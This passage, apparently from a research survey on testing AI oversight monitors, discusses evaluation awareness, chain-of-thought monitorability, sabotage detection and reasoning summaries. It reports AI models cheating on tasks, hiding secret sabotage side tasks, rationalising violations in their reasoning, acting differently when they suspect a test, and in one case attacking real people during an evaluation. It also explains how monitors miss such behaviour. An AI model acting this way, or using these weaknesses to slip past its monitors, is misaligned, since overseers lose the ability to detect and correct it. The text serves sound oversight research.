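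Researchers can get around this problem by training a model to give a visible sign whenever it has the property. Models trained to keep a secret word are a simpler case, because the secret is the same in every conversation. Whether a model recognizes a test varies from prompt to prompt, so each run needs its own label. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. After training on these documents, Qwen added the sign too, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers then had another model cut those passages from Qwen's reasoning traces and trained Qwen on the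 edited versions, keeping the sign in the final answer.

A planted label is only as reliable as the checks on it. The original Qwen almost never produced the sign. After training, the model produced the sign on 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when the system prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family. The rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also said the model was being evaluated. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every dataset in that comparison.

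When left to judge for itself, the model produced the sign mainly in response to exam-like formats, including on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original Qwen also often mentioned in its reasoning that the user seemed to be probing it, but the model did not respond to this clue, which correlated slightly negatively with the sign across prompts. On two sets of tasks involving tools, the sign stayed rare (6.3% and 0.4%) even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The sign's presence is therefore better evidence than its absence, and the sign is a poor label for studying agents.

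Donnelly and colleagues used the sign as the correct answer when testing three ways of reading activations saved before it appeared: probes, the Jacobian Lens (which converts activations into likely words), and an Activation Oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations). They measured how often each method ranked a run with the sign above a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best versions reached medians of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, over four benchmarks. These scores overstate how well the methods work, since each is the best of ten or more variants on the same data. On one benchmark, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign almost perfectly (0.97), so a method could score well there without detecting any recognition of a test.

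The label shows that the readers missed something, but not why. The sign was stable when the researchers reran a prompt, so the prompt largely determined it, and a reader with enough information about this model could have predicted it. The readers may have failed because they were built for the original Qwen, or because the researchers saved too little data at too few positions.

A planted trait also may not resemble a natural one. The test used one model and one training recipe, and Donnelly and colleagues concede that a model that prints a sign has not entirely hidden its awareness. That probably makes the test easier than the real problem. If so, the poor results are more informative than good ones would have been.

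### Replaying a run with one action changed

A long agent run can go wrong at any of dozens of steps, and a monitor that notices the failure may still blame the wrong one. Benchmarks that test whether a monitor can find the decisive step usually treat a person's or a model's opinion as the truth. People can dispute these labels, and a monitor can match them by using a shortcut. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step matches the label 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

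Their alternative is an experiment in which agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so software can restore the exact state before any step. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue on its own. It does this five times.

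The agent might have recovered on a second try anyway, so the software also restarts the run five times from the same point with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates. If the replacement succeeds four times out of five and the placebo once, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Canale and Soulis used only failures in which restarts with the original action succeeded at most one time in five. That left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps.

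Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 diagnosing models, with 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There were five runs that no model repaired. A strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was forced to make its change at the last step, so that old shortcut doesn't work here.

Replay comes closer than the hint test to establishing what mattered in a particular run, but with five continuations on each side, one lucky success changes the result by 20 percentage points. A successful repair may not identify the original mistake, because a good later action can make up for an earlier slip. If a run contains two independent mistakes, correcting either one alone may not fix the run. The method also needs an environment that software can rewind, which excludes most incidents involving live websites or real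 people. The agents in this study were making honest mistakes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that hide what they are doing.

In a second test, supervisors watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at explaining failures afterwards, was the weakest of the five supervisors, and its score fell by 14.5 points on the same runs. The drop can't be attributed to the monitor alone, because the live supervisor had less information and a different task. It saw only the run so far, didn't know whether the run would fail, and could act only at certain steps. Successful runs were mixed in to catch false alarms, but 18 of the 25 came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in principle have recognized them by the agent's style.

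### Tests that the model recognises

Even accurate labels describe only the runs in the test set, and current models often suspect they are in a test. Developers usually measure this suspicion by having a language model search reasoning traces for remarks about being tested.

Counting the times a model says unprompted that it is being evaluated gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterward, identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

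A model that suspects it is being tested can spoil a test of a monitor in two ways. It may behave well because of that suspicion, which leaves few bad runs to score. Its trace may also debate whether the task is a test, which could make the monitor more likely to flag the run than it would be in ordinary use. A simple check for the second problem is to score the monitor separately on runs with and without such remarks, though the runs without them will include some in which the model recognized the test but didn't say so.

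It is harder to establish how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of whether awareness of a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

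Bad behaviour should still be labelled as bad when the model suspected it was being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A researcher who relabelled such runs as harmless because of the model's reasoning about a simulation would be taking the ground truth from the trace instead of from what the model did.

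Even when every test case is labelled correctly, the choice of test cases can also change how well a monitor scores. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how the harmful runs were produced. Anyone comparing two monitors, or two kinds of record, therefore has to use the same runs for both.

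## Changing the monitor while the record stays fixed

Suppose a monitor passes a run in which the agent cheated. A second monitor reads the same record, flags the run and points to the line that shows the cheating. The record contained the evidence, so the first monitor's miss was a method failure. One such success is enough to show this, however many other monitors fail.

If every monitor fails, the record may contain no sign of the cheating, or it may contain a sign that none of the monitors could recognise. Unanimous failure is evidence of proxy failure but doesn't prove it, and the evidence is stronger when the monitors differ from one another. Ten copies of one model with slightly different prompts would probably miss most of the same signs.

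### What the second monitor may know

The argument fails if the second monitor gets evidence from outside the record. Evaluators can cause this by accident when they give a monitor the correct answer, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues show in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). The researchers had three frontier models write numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, language models looked for it in all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models, one of which had also written solutions, then acted as monitors and judged whether each solution contained an error.

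Without a reference answer, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a coin toss scores 50%. With a reference answer that they were told was correct, the monitors averaged 79.6%. A rule that only compares each solution's final answer with the reference, without reading any steps, scores 88.8%, so the monitors' gain does not prove that the solutions contained evidence they had been missing. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, detection fell by an average of 8 points when monitors had the reference answer, though the sample is too small to establish a real decline.

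The researchers also told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Detection was 66 points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 55% of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact false step unaided, it now passed the solution. These are clear method failures, because the solutions hadn't changed and the monitors had already found the errors. Strong monitors were just as vulnerable, and Fable 5's detection rate fell from 83% to 19%.

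A fair replacement monitor gets the same record and the same definition of the target property as the original. It may have more skill and general knowledge, such as a better grasp of physics, but no facts about the case beyond those in the record.

### Freezing the records and matching false alarms

The researcher first saves the exact text that every monitor will read. Giving one monitor a shortened copy because it can't take in a long transcript changes the record as well as the monitor. The researcher also shouldn't count a missing verdict as a pass. Fable 5 returned no verdict on three solutions, and treating those as passes would record misses that never happened.

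The researcher then changes one thing about the monitor at a time: the model used, how long it may think, its instructions or its training. A person can also replace the model, like the expert who rejected the security flaw that three model judges had accepted. If outside readers can't follow a trace, the monitored model itself is worth trying as the monitor.

Detection rates mean little until the monitors raise false alarms equally often. These are the results for five of the eight physics monitors without a reference answer:

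| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected the most errors because it flagged nearly everything. A researcher who accepted its flags without checking them would count almost every miss by another monitor as a method failure.

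Gemini 3.1 Pro also detected more errors than Fable 5, but it raised false alarms more than four times as often. If the researcher also flagged a random one in seven of the solutions that Fable 5 passed, Fable 5's false alarm rate would rise to about 18% and its detection rate to about 77%, both level with Gemini's. Choosing the extra flags by Fable 5's stated confidence should work better than choosing them at random, so Gemini's higher detection rate doesn't make it the better monitor.

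For monitors that give a score, the usual method is to set each one's threshold so that it flags the same small share of honest runs, perhaps 1%. This takes many honest runs, since 1% of the 130 sound solutions in the physics study is about one solution. Monitors can differ greatly. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), some models missed fewer than 10% of bad cases and others missed about 70%, and false-alarm rates also varied widely.

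When a researcher tries many monitors, some will succeed by luck. If eight monitors each flagged 5% of runs at random, about a third of all runs would have at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The researcher should therefore choose the best monitor or prompt using one set of records and score it on another.

It also helps to ask the monitor where the evidence is, because a correct flag given for the wrong reason doesn't show that the record contained the evidence. The physics monitors flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but named the first false step in only 26%. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, since the physicists and the language models picked the same step only about half the time.

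### Stronger models and better instructions

A larger monitor often helps, but the gains can shrink as size increases. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared monitors of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics solutions from models that had learned to exploit a loophole. Detection improved with size in every setting, but the largest monitor was not much better than the middle one. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a small Qwen model that reasons before answering missed markedly fewer cases than a related model that answers directly. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. Running one model with several limits on its thinking would isolate that effect.

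Instructions are cheaper to change and can matter more. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this on records for which the best achievable score is known exactly. An assistant serves several customers, one of them asks for a personal detail, and the monitor must decide whether the assistant gave out another customer's data. The ceiling for any monitor is

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½·TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records of leaking and clean runs are, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no record could come from both). Xu set it by controlling how many leaks produced a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. If half the leaks do, TV is 0.5 and the ceiling is 75%.

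When no leak had the wrong type, all nine monitors scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leak had the wrong type, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the monitors averaged 60.9%. Since the record contained enough information for a perfect score, the 39-point gap was due to the monitors' methods.

Xu then added one sentence to the prompt that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. The monitors ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may need the added sentence less.

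The same sentence made no difference when leaks were indistinguishable from genuine values (50.3% before, 49.2% after). Asking monitors to imagine how the assistant would have answered with different customer data didn't help in that case either (50.4%). Controls like these are valuable because if a prompt helps when the record holds no evidence, the test is flawed. An earlier version of Xu's test had such a flaw. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without recognising a leak. Two frontier models had checked and approved all 40 scenarios.

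### When a much stronger monitor barely helps

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the stated word limit. Another favoured responses labelled as Gemini's over Claude's, in pairs that people had rated equal. The third favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favoured in an average of 87% of cases. The monitors saw the task and the reasoning trace but not the output, and the strongest flagged only 18% of these cases.

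That monitor was GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini with it raised the average score for detecting the behaviour from 0.04 to 0.13. The average score for identifying which reward a model had trained on rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Guessing by coin toss would score about 0.25 on either measure.

The pattern of the stronger monitor's gains suggests that the record was the main problem. All the gains came from the word-limit and coding tasks, where some traces listed many topics to cover or contained a draft of the code, and a more capable reader could infer more from them. The stronger monitor detected no more cases on the judging task, where it had the most room to improve, because the traces rarely discussed any preference for Gemini. In some coding runs the trace had shrunk to phrases like "Output code". When the researchers retrained the models in a way that made them state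 the reward in their traces, the same monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%.

The threshold may have affected the result. Both monitors scored below chance because they flagged so few runs, and a monitor that flags nothing scores zero even if it rates the bad runs as slightly more suspicious. The comparison would be stronger if both monitors had produced graded scores and been evaluated at the same false-alarm rate.

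The word-limit task also shows why failure by every monitor doesn't prove proxy failure. Yan and Hewitt gave those traces to the original, untrained models and had them write the answers. These answers exceeded the limit 85–93% of the time, whereas only about one in ten of the same models' ordinary answers did. The traces therefore carried evidence that the answer would be too long, but neither monitor got much of it by reading them. This is close to a proxy failure if the monitor may only read the trace, but it is a method failure if the monitor may rerun a model from it.

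### Measuring the trace and the monitor separately

A researcher can check directly what a trace contains instead of inferring it from whether monitors succeed. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with eight kinds of misleading hints, including the familiar endorsement from a professor. One language model was told what the hint was and judged whether the monitored model acknowledged using it. A different language model acted as the monitor and looked for misbehaviour in general.

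For Qwen3-14B, the study estimates that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it in 16.5% of all cases. The model followed a hint and got past the monitor in only 2.3% of all cases, but in 54.7% the monitor raised a false alarm, flagging the model although it had kept its original answer. The monitor missed little because it flagged so much, even though the model often didn't acknowledge the hint in its traces. The miss rate alone would therefore make both the traces and the monitor look better than they were.

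Some of the false alarms are plain misreadings. In one trace, the model wrote that it was confused because its own analysis gave B but the metadata gave C, and it decided to trust its analysis. The monitor still flagged it for relying on the metadata. Changing the monitor can also lead to fewer false alarms but more misses. Under the same setup, GPT-4o mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5 Nano rarely raised any but missed more.

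The formulas have a serious weakness, however, because they account for how often the monitor flags runs but not whether it flags the right ones. Yang and colleagues calculate misses by multiplying the share of runs the monitor passed by the share that followed the hint, as if the two were independent. Suppose 20 of 100 runs follow the hint, the other 80 keep their original answer, and the monitor flags 60. The formulas give 0.4 × 20 = 8 misses and 0.6 × 80 = 48 false alarms. But the 60 flagged runs could include all 20 that followed the hint or none of them, so the true number of misses could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

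Counting run by run solves this problem. A run that follows the hint, acknowledges it and still passes the monitor is a method failure. A run that follows the hint, never mentions it and passes is probably a proxy failure, unless another monitor finds some other clue. This keeps the two checks separate, which is the useful part of the design.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model as a monitor, using 7,352 pairs of reports in which one verdict was right and the other wrong, so that it would prefer the right one. It scored best on six of the eight kinds of hint. But the training examples covered the same hints and question sets as the test, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. Training lowered the score on science questions from 81.5 to 52.7 when the hint claimed that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. A researcher who trains a monitor should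 hold out whole kinds of misbehaviour from training, as well as individual runs.

### Monitors that do worse with more to read

Extra information often makes real monitors worse, though it can't hurt an ideal monitor, which can ignore whatever doesn't help. In tests across three environments where agents had a secret sabotage task, monitors that judged selected passages beat monitors that judged all the reasoning and actions in seven of eight combinations of monitor and environment. Leaving out the reasoning altogether was usually a mistake, though. Monitors that saw only actions did worst in five of the eight combinations and best in none.

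The method, called extract-and-evaluate, selected passages and scored them in two stages. First, a model read the whole record and copied out the passages that looked suspicious. Then a second model gave the score after seeing only those passages and a description of the assigned task. On short coding tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini in both roles and the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, this detected 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the next-best method. Because the first stage read the full record, the two stages together count as a different monitor of the same record, and their extra detections reveal method failures by the monitor that read everything at once.

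The transcripts suggest why selecting passages helped. Monitors that read all of the agent's reasoning came across the sabotage task there and assumed the user had asked for it, even though they could also see the user's full instructions. With most of the reasoning removed, the mismatch between the task and the instructions was easier to notice. The method helped less in an environment with long transcripts, because the model selecting the passages often made the same mistake and left out the most incriminating ones. The second model then judged a proxy that lacked the strongest evidence. Smaller monitors benefited most from the selection, so the effect may be weaker in today's best models.

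*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found the same pattern in individual cases. Its monitors judged whether a model's response broke a set of written principles, once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning trace included. In some cases, a monitor caught the violation from the answer but approved the same response after reading a trace that rationalised it. These cases became more common as training continued. Diagnosing them doesn't require a second monitor, because the first monitor's initial judgment shows that the answer contained enough evidence to catch the violation.

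### People who run the wrong check

Human reviewers can fail in similar ways. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent. Each person had six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

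They fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did at least some checking beyond what the study required, so most of the failures weren't due to simple inaction:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated fault | 5 |
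| Produced output that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero, but a test with cancelled charges would not have exposed it. The faulty code was on screen throughout, so failing to notice the defect was a method failure, but in most cases the reviewer never produced the output that would have made it obvious.

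Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, which is a good reason to give every reviewer the same cases. The reviewers' confidence was little help in telling good reviews from bad. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements four or five out of five.

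A reviewer who can run code adds to the record while reading it. If two reviewers start with the same files and one of them tests a refund, they no longer have the same evidence. A researcher who wants a strict comparison can give every reviewer the same saved test results. Otherwise, choosing which test to run is part of the monitoring method, and picking the wrong one is a failure of the method even if the reviewer reads every result correctly.

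## Changing the record while the monitor stays fixed

The reverse experiment keeps one monitor and varies what it reads. The researcher takes 100 runs in which an agent cheated and a set of honest runs, and gives the monitor four versions of each: the actions alone, a summary of the reasoning, the raw trace, and the raw trace with the actions. If the monitor misses a cheat when it reads only the actions but catches it when it also reads the trace, the obvious conclusion is that the actions lacked the evidence.

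That conclusion can be wrong. The line that special-cases the number 7 may have been in the actions, and a remark in the trace about hardcoding it may only have made the line easier to notice. The researcher should try a stronger monitor on the actions alone before calling the miss a proxy failure.

The reverse result is much more conclusive, because a monitor that catches a cheat from the actions but misses it when given both has misjudged evidence it had. Similar reasoning applies to summaries. A summariser that reads only the trace can't add evidence about the run that the trace lacked (the data-processing inequality in information theory). So if a monitor reliably catches more cheats from summaries than from raw traces at the same false-alarm rate, its extra misses on the traces are method failures.

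Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers report results for actions only, reasoning only, and everything together. Their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison with and without reasoning, but the tasks and measures differ too much to compare results across companies. Their list has no condition for summaries, which are often all an outsider sees of the reasoning. An experiment that adds this condition should test the summary alone and alongside the actions, since outside monitors would normally read the two together.

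### Comparing verdicts run by run

The researcher should create every version of the record by removing parts from the same saved runs. Rerunning the agent with its reasoning switched off might change its behavior, and the comparison would then mix that change with the change in the record.

Using the same runs also lets the researcher compare verdicts one by one. Suppose the monitor catches 60 of the 100 cheats from the actions alone and 75 from the actions and trace together. It may have gained 15 and lost none, or gained 35 and lost 20. In the second case, the monitor missed 20 cheats with the trace that it had caught without it. The first case is also stronger evidence that the trace made a difference. If the trace had no effect and each changed verdict were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 0 would occur about 0.006% of the time, and one at least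 as uneven as 35 to 20 about 6% of the time.

Language models can also give different verdicts on identical text, so the monitor should read each version several times. If 10 of 100 verdicts change on a second reading of the same record, some of the 35 gains and 20 losses are noise.

Each version of the record needs its own threshold, set on honest runs in that version. Raw traces often contain ideas that the model tried and dropped, which can make honest work look suspicious. A threshold chosen for actions might therefore produce both more catches and more false alarms when applied to raw traces.

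Researchers need to control for length because fuller records are usually longer. In METR's monitoring experiments, 23% of the runs were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to process, mostly because they included reasoning. METR gave each of these runs a suspicion score of zero, which counts as a miss if the agent did the side task. A researcher can compare the summary with an equally long random excerpt from the raw trace. If the monitor does better with the summary, brevity alone doesn't explain the summary's advantage. Padding the actions with harmless log output tests whether length alone lowers detection.

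The monitor may also be more familiar with one format than another. It has probably seen many polished summaries and fewer raw traces, which can be terse and oddly worded. To control for this, the researcher can have a language model restate the whole trace in clear prose without shortening it. Differences in the monitor's performance between the raw and restated versions then point to style, while differences between the restated version and the summary point to omission. A simpler check is to ask the monitor for a plain fact that every version contains, such as which file the agent edited. If it gets this wrong more often from the raw trace, it has trouble reading that format. The researcher should also tune the monitor's instructions separately for each version, using runs excluded from the score.

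### What monitors gained from reading the reasoning

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave monitors a model's reasoning, its actions and final outputs, or all of these. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. For one monitored model, o4-mini, the monitor's score also rose faster with extra thinking time when it could read the reasoning. The traces stayed the same, so the monitor had been misreading some of them when it had less time.

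The clearest numbers come from METR's experiments, in which agents had a secret side task. The rates below cover runs in which the agent completed that task. They are averages over several monitors, each with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms.

| Agent | Caught with reasoning hidden | Caught with reasoning shown | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (raw traces) | 52% | 80% | 28 of 48 points (58%) |
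| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summaries) | 72% | 78% | 6 of 28 points (21%) |

These figures include METR's corrections from July 2026. The original January version reported a gain of more than 50 points from GPT-5's reasoning, and people may still quote that number.

The last column helps to show whether Claude's summaries left out evidence or monitors had little left to catch. Even as a share of the misses, the gain was much smaller for Claude, which suggests that the summaries left out evidence. This isn't conclusive, because the side tasks that monitors missed in Claude's actions may also have been harder to spot in its reasoning.

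The two columns of catch rates also come from different sets of runs, because METR could use only some of its main tasks when it collected visible reasoning. OpenAI asked METR to let only OpenAI's models monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, so the averages may not cover the same monitors. There were around 120 honest runs, so a 5% threshold depends on about six of them, and METR's confidence intervals for individual pairs of agent and monitor were sometimes around 50 points wide. The gain is probably real, but its size of 28 points is uncertain.

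### Tracing the misses to the record or the monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol monitored two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The monitor read a model's reasoning, its actions or the full record. It did substantially better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier model from its reasoning or the full record, but easier to monitor from its actions.

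OpenAI found that most of the drop in scores from reasoning came from Astra writing shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence. Some traces were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests. The drop remains in practice, because a monitor has to read traces of whatever length Astra writes. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than the earlier model's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

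Other misses had different causes. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. This looks like a proxy failure for a monitor that reads only the reasoning. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than the earlier model's did, so some of the missing evidence was in the outputs. On coding tasks with impossible constraints, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI attributed the gap on short traces in these tasks mostly to the monitor's cutoff for flagging, which makes it largely a method failure, though the mild wording also contributed.

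In a third test, the monitor had to judge whether the agent had permission to act. Most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the labels. In some of these, the user had given approval in a later message, which a monitor that read only the reasoning had no access to.

A record with more reasoning isn't always better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. A monitor that read everything, and that OpenAI had set to flag liberally, caught almost all of the sabotage. The value of a record therefore depends on what the agent is doing and whether it is trying to hide it, so a ranking of records from one kind of test may not hold in another.

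### Cheats that the actions don't give away

An average over all cheats can hide how much a monitor depends on the reasoning. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied 1,095 cheats by an agent on command-line coding tasks. They isolated the 251 cheats (23%) that a monitor reading everything caught and another reading only the actions missed. The other 77% or so were detectable from the actions, so they provide little evidence about whether reading the reasoning helps.

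Suppose there are 100 cheats, of which 77 show in the actions, and two monitors read the full record:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 77 visible in the actions | 76 | 70 |
| Caught among the other 23 | 5 | 11 |
| Caught overall | 81 | 81 |

Monitor A misses 18 of the 23 cheats for which it needs the reasoning, and monitor B catches more than twice as many of those 23 as A does. Yet if both raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, both have a respectable-looking balanced accuracy of 88%. If the reasoning became useless, a monitor that had caught every cheat would still catch 77% of them.

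The same dilution makes reasoning look less important than it is. The dataset's creators reported that removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's ranking score (how often it rates a cheat as more suspicious than an honest run) only from 0.97 to 0.92. If the whole fall came from a 23% minority, the score within that minority would have fallen by about 0.22. Shiromani and Richter saw more extreme dilution when they altered the traces but left the actions unchanged. One monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 73% on a random sample of cheats, but from 96% to 4% on the minority.

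The size of the minority ranged from 10% to 44% of the cheats, depending on the monitor reading the actions and its false-alarm rate. It also depended on the kind of cheating. About 34% of the cheats that involved hollow or partial work belonged to the minority, compared with 9% of those that involved tampering. Unfinished work often looks innocent in a list of commands, so a test set made up mostly of tampering would make reasoning seem unnecessary.

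The researchers' choice of the 251 cheats also favors monitors that read the full record, because one such monitor had already caught all of them. The group therefore excludes cheats that escape notice in both the reasoning and the actions. For a diagnosis, it is better to select every cheat that a good monitor misses when it reads only the actions, whether or not anyone catches it from the full record, and then score a different monitor on that set.

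### Who can read the raw reasoning

These experiments need raw reasoning traces, which the largest developers mostly withhold. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning of its current models. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but summaries are off by default for newer models. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists the full reasoning as available for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

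| Model | What an outside reader gets |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and all Claude 5 models | No reasoning text by default, a summary on request |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | A summary by default |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full reasoning |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking | The full reasoning |

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and similar interfaces often summarise intermediate steps or hide some of them. Davies and Bearman rate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as giving outsiders only partial access to raw traces and details of model architecture. They acknowledge reasons for caution, such as the risk that competitors will train on the traces or that the traces will contain dangerous information. But several developers shared raw traces with METR for a risk assessment in early 2026, and Google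 DeepMind has said it may share them when a specific safety check calls for it.

Gaps in access can limit what an outside evaluator can compare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it didn't have access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a summary can drop or invent

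Anthropic's documentation says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but the ideas that matter to a user may not include the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose a model answers a history question after a professor has endorsed option C. The model starts its trace by writing that the answer must be C because the professor would know. It then checks some dates, finds that they point to B, considers whether an earlier event might make C correct, writes that it isn't sure, and answers C. A summariser might write only that the model compared the dates and concluded that C fits best.

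That sentence leaves out the professor, which was the best clue for detecting outside influence. It also leaves out the doubt, which matters if the target property is false confidence. In the raw trace, the answer came before the derivation, a sign that the later reasoning may be rationalisation, but the summary puts the comparison first. The summary also includes an invented claim that the dates supported C, when in the trace they didn't.

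Summaries can also add steps that are missing from the trace. If a trace contained the answer to the earlier number-sequence problem but not the intermediate numbers, a summary might still describe the model as working through the sequence, and a monitor reading that summary would not detect the omission.

Dropping material can also help sometimes. OpenAI found that some honest coding runs by GPT-5.6 Sol looked suspicious to the monitor because the traces contained shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed. A summary without those attempts might cause fewer false alarms. Summaries may also help human readers. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users who had looked for errors in a raw trace, and many described such traces as too long, repetitive and badly organised.

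### Testing summaries on an open-weight model

A researcher can measure how much worse a monitor performs on summaries than on full reasoning traces by summarizing traces from a model that exposes them. One candidate is GLM-5.3-Flash, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses as a comparison model partly because its full reasoning is visible.

The model first attempts tasks where the researcher can establish independently whether it cheated. A second model summarises each raw trace. Its prompt doesn't include what the monitor is looking for, because a summariser with that information would keep the incriminating parts. The same monitor judges the raw trace and the summary in separate conversations. A person who hasn't seen the verdicts marks the passages in each raw trace that reveal the cheating and notes whether their content survives in the summary.

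Suppose the monitor consistently catches 100 cheats from the raw traces. When it reads summaries instead, it misses 34 of the 40 cheats whose summaries lost the revealing passage and six of the 60 whose summaries kept it. Those six misses are method failures.

The omissions may not explain all 34 misses, even though they look like proxy failures, because the passages that summarisers drop may also be brief or vague ones that the monitor only just caught in the raw trace. To test whether the omissions caused the misses, the researcher puts the missing passage back into each of the 34 summaries and asks for a new verdict. In a separate placebo run, the researcher adds an unrelated passage of the same length from the same trace. If the monitor catches 29 with the real passage and three with the placebo, the missing passages account for about 26 of the 34 misses. The other misses need a closer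 look, since the rest of the summary may have made the restored passage look harmless.

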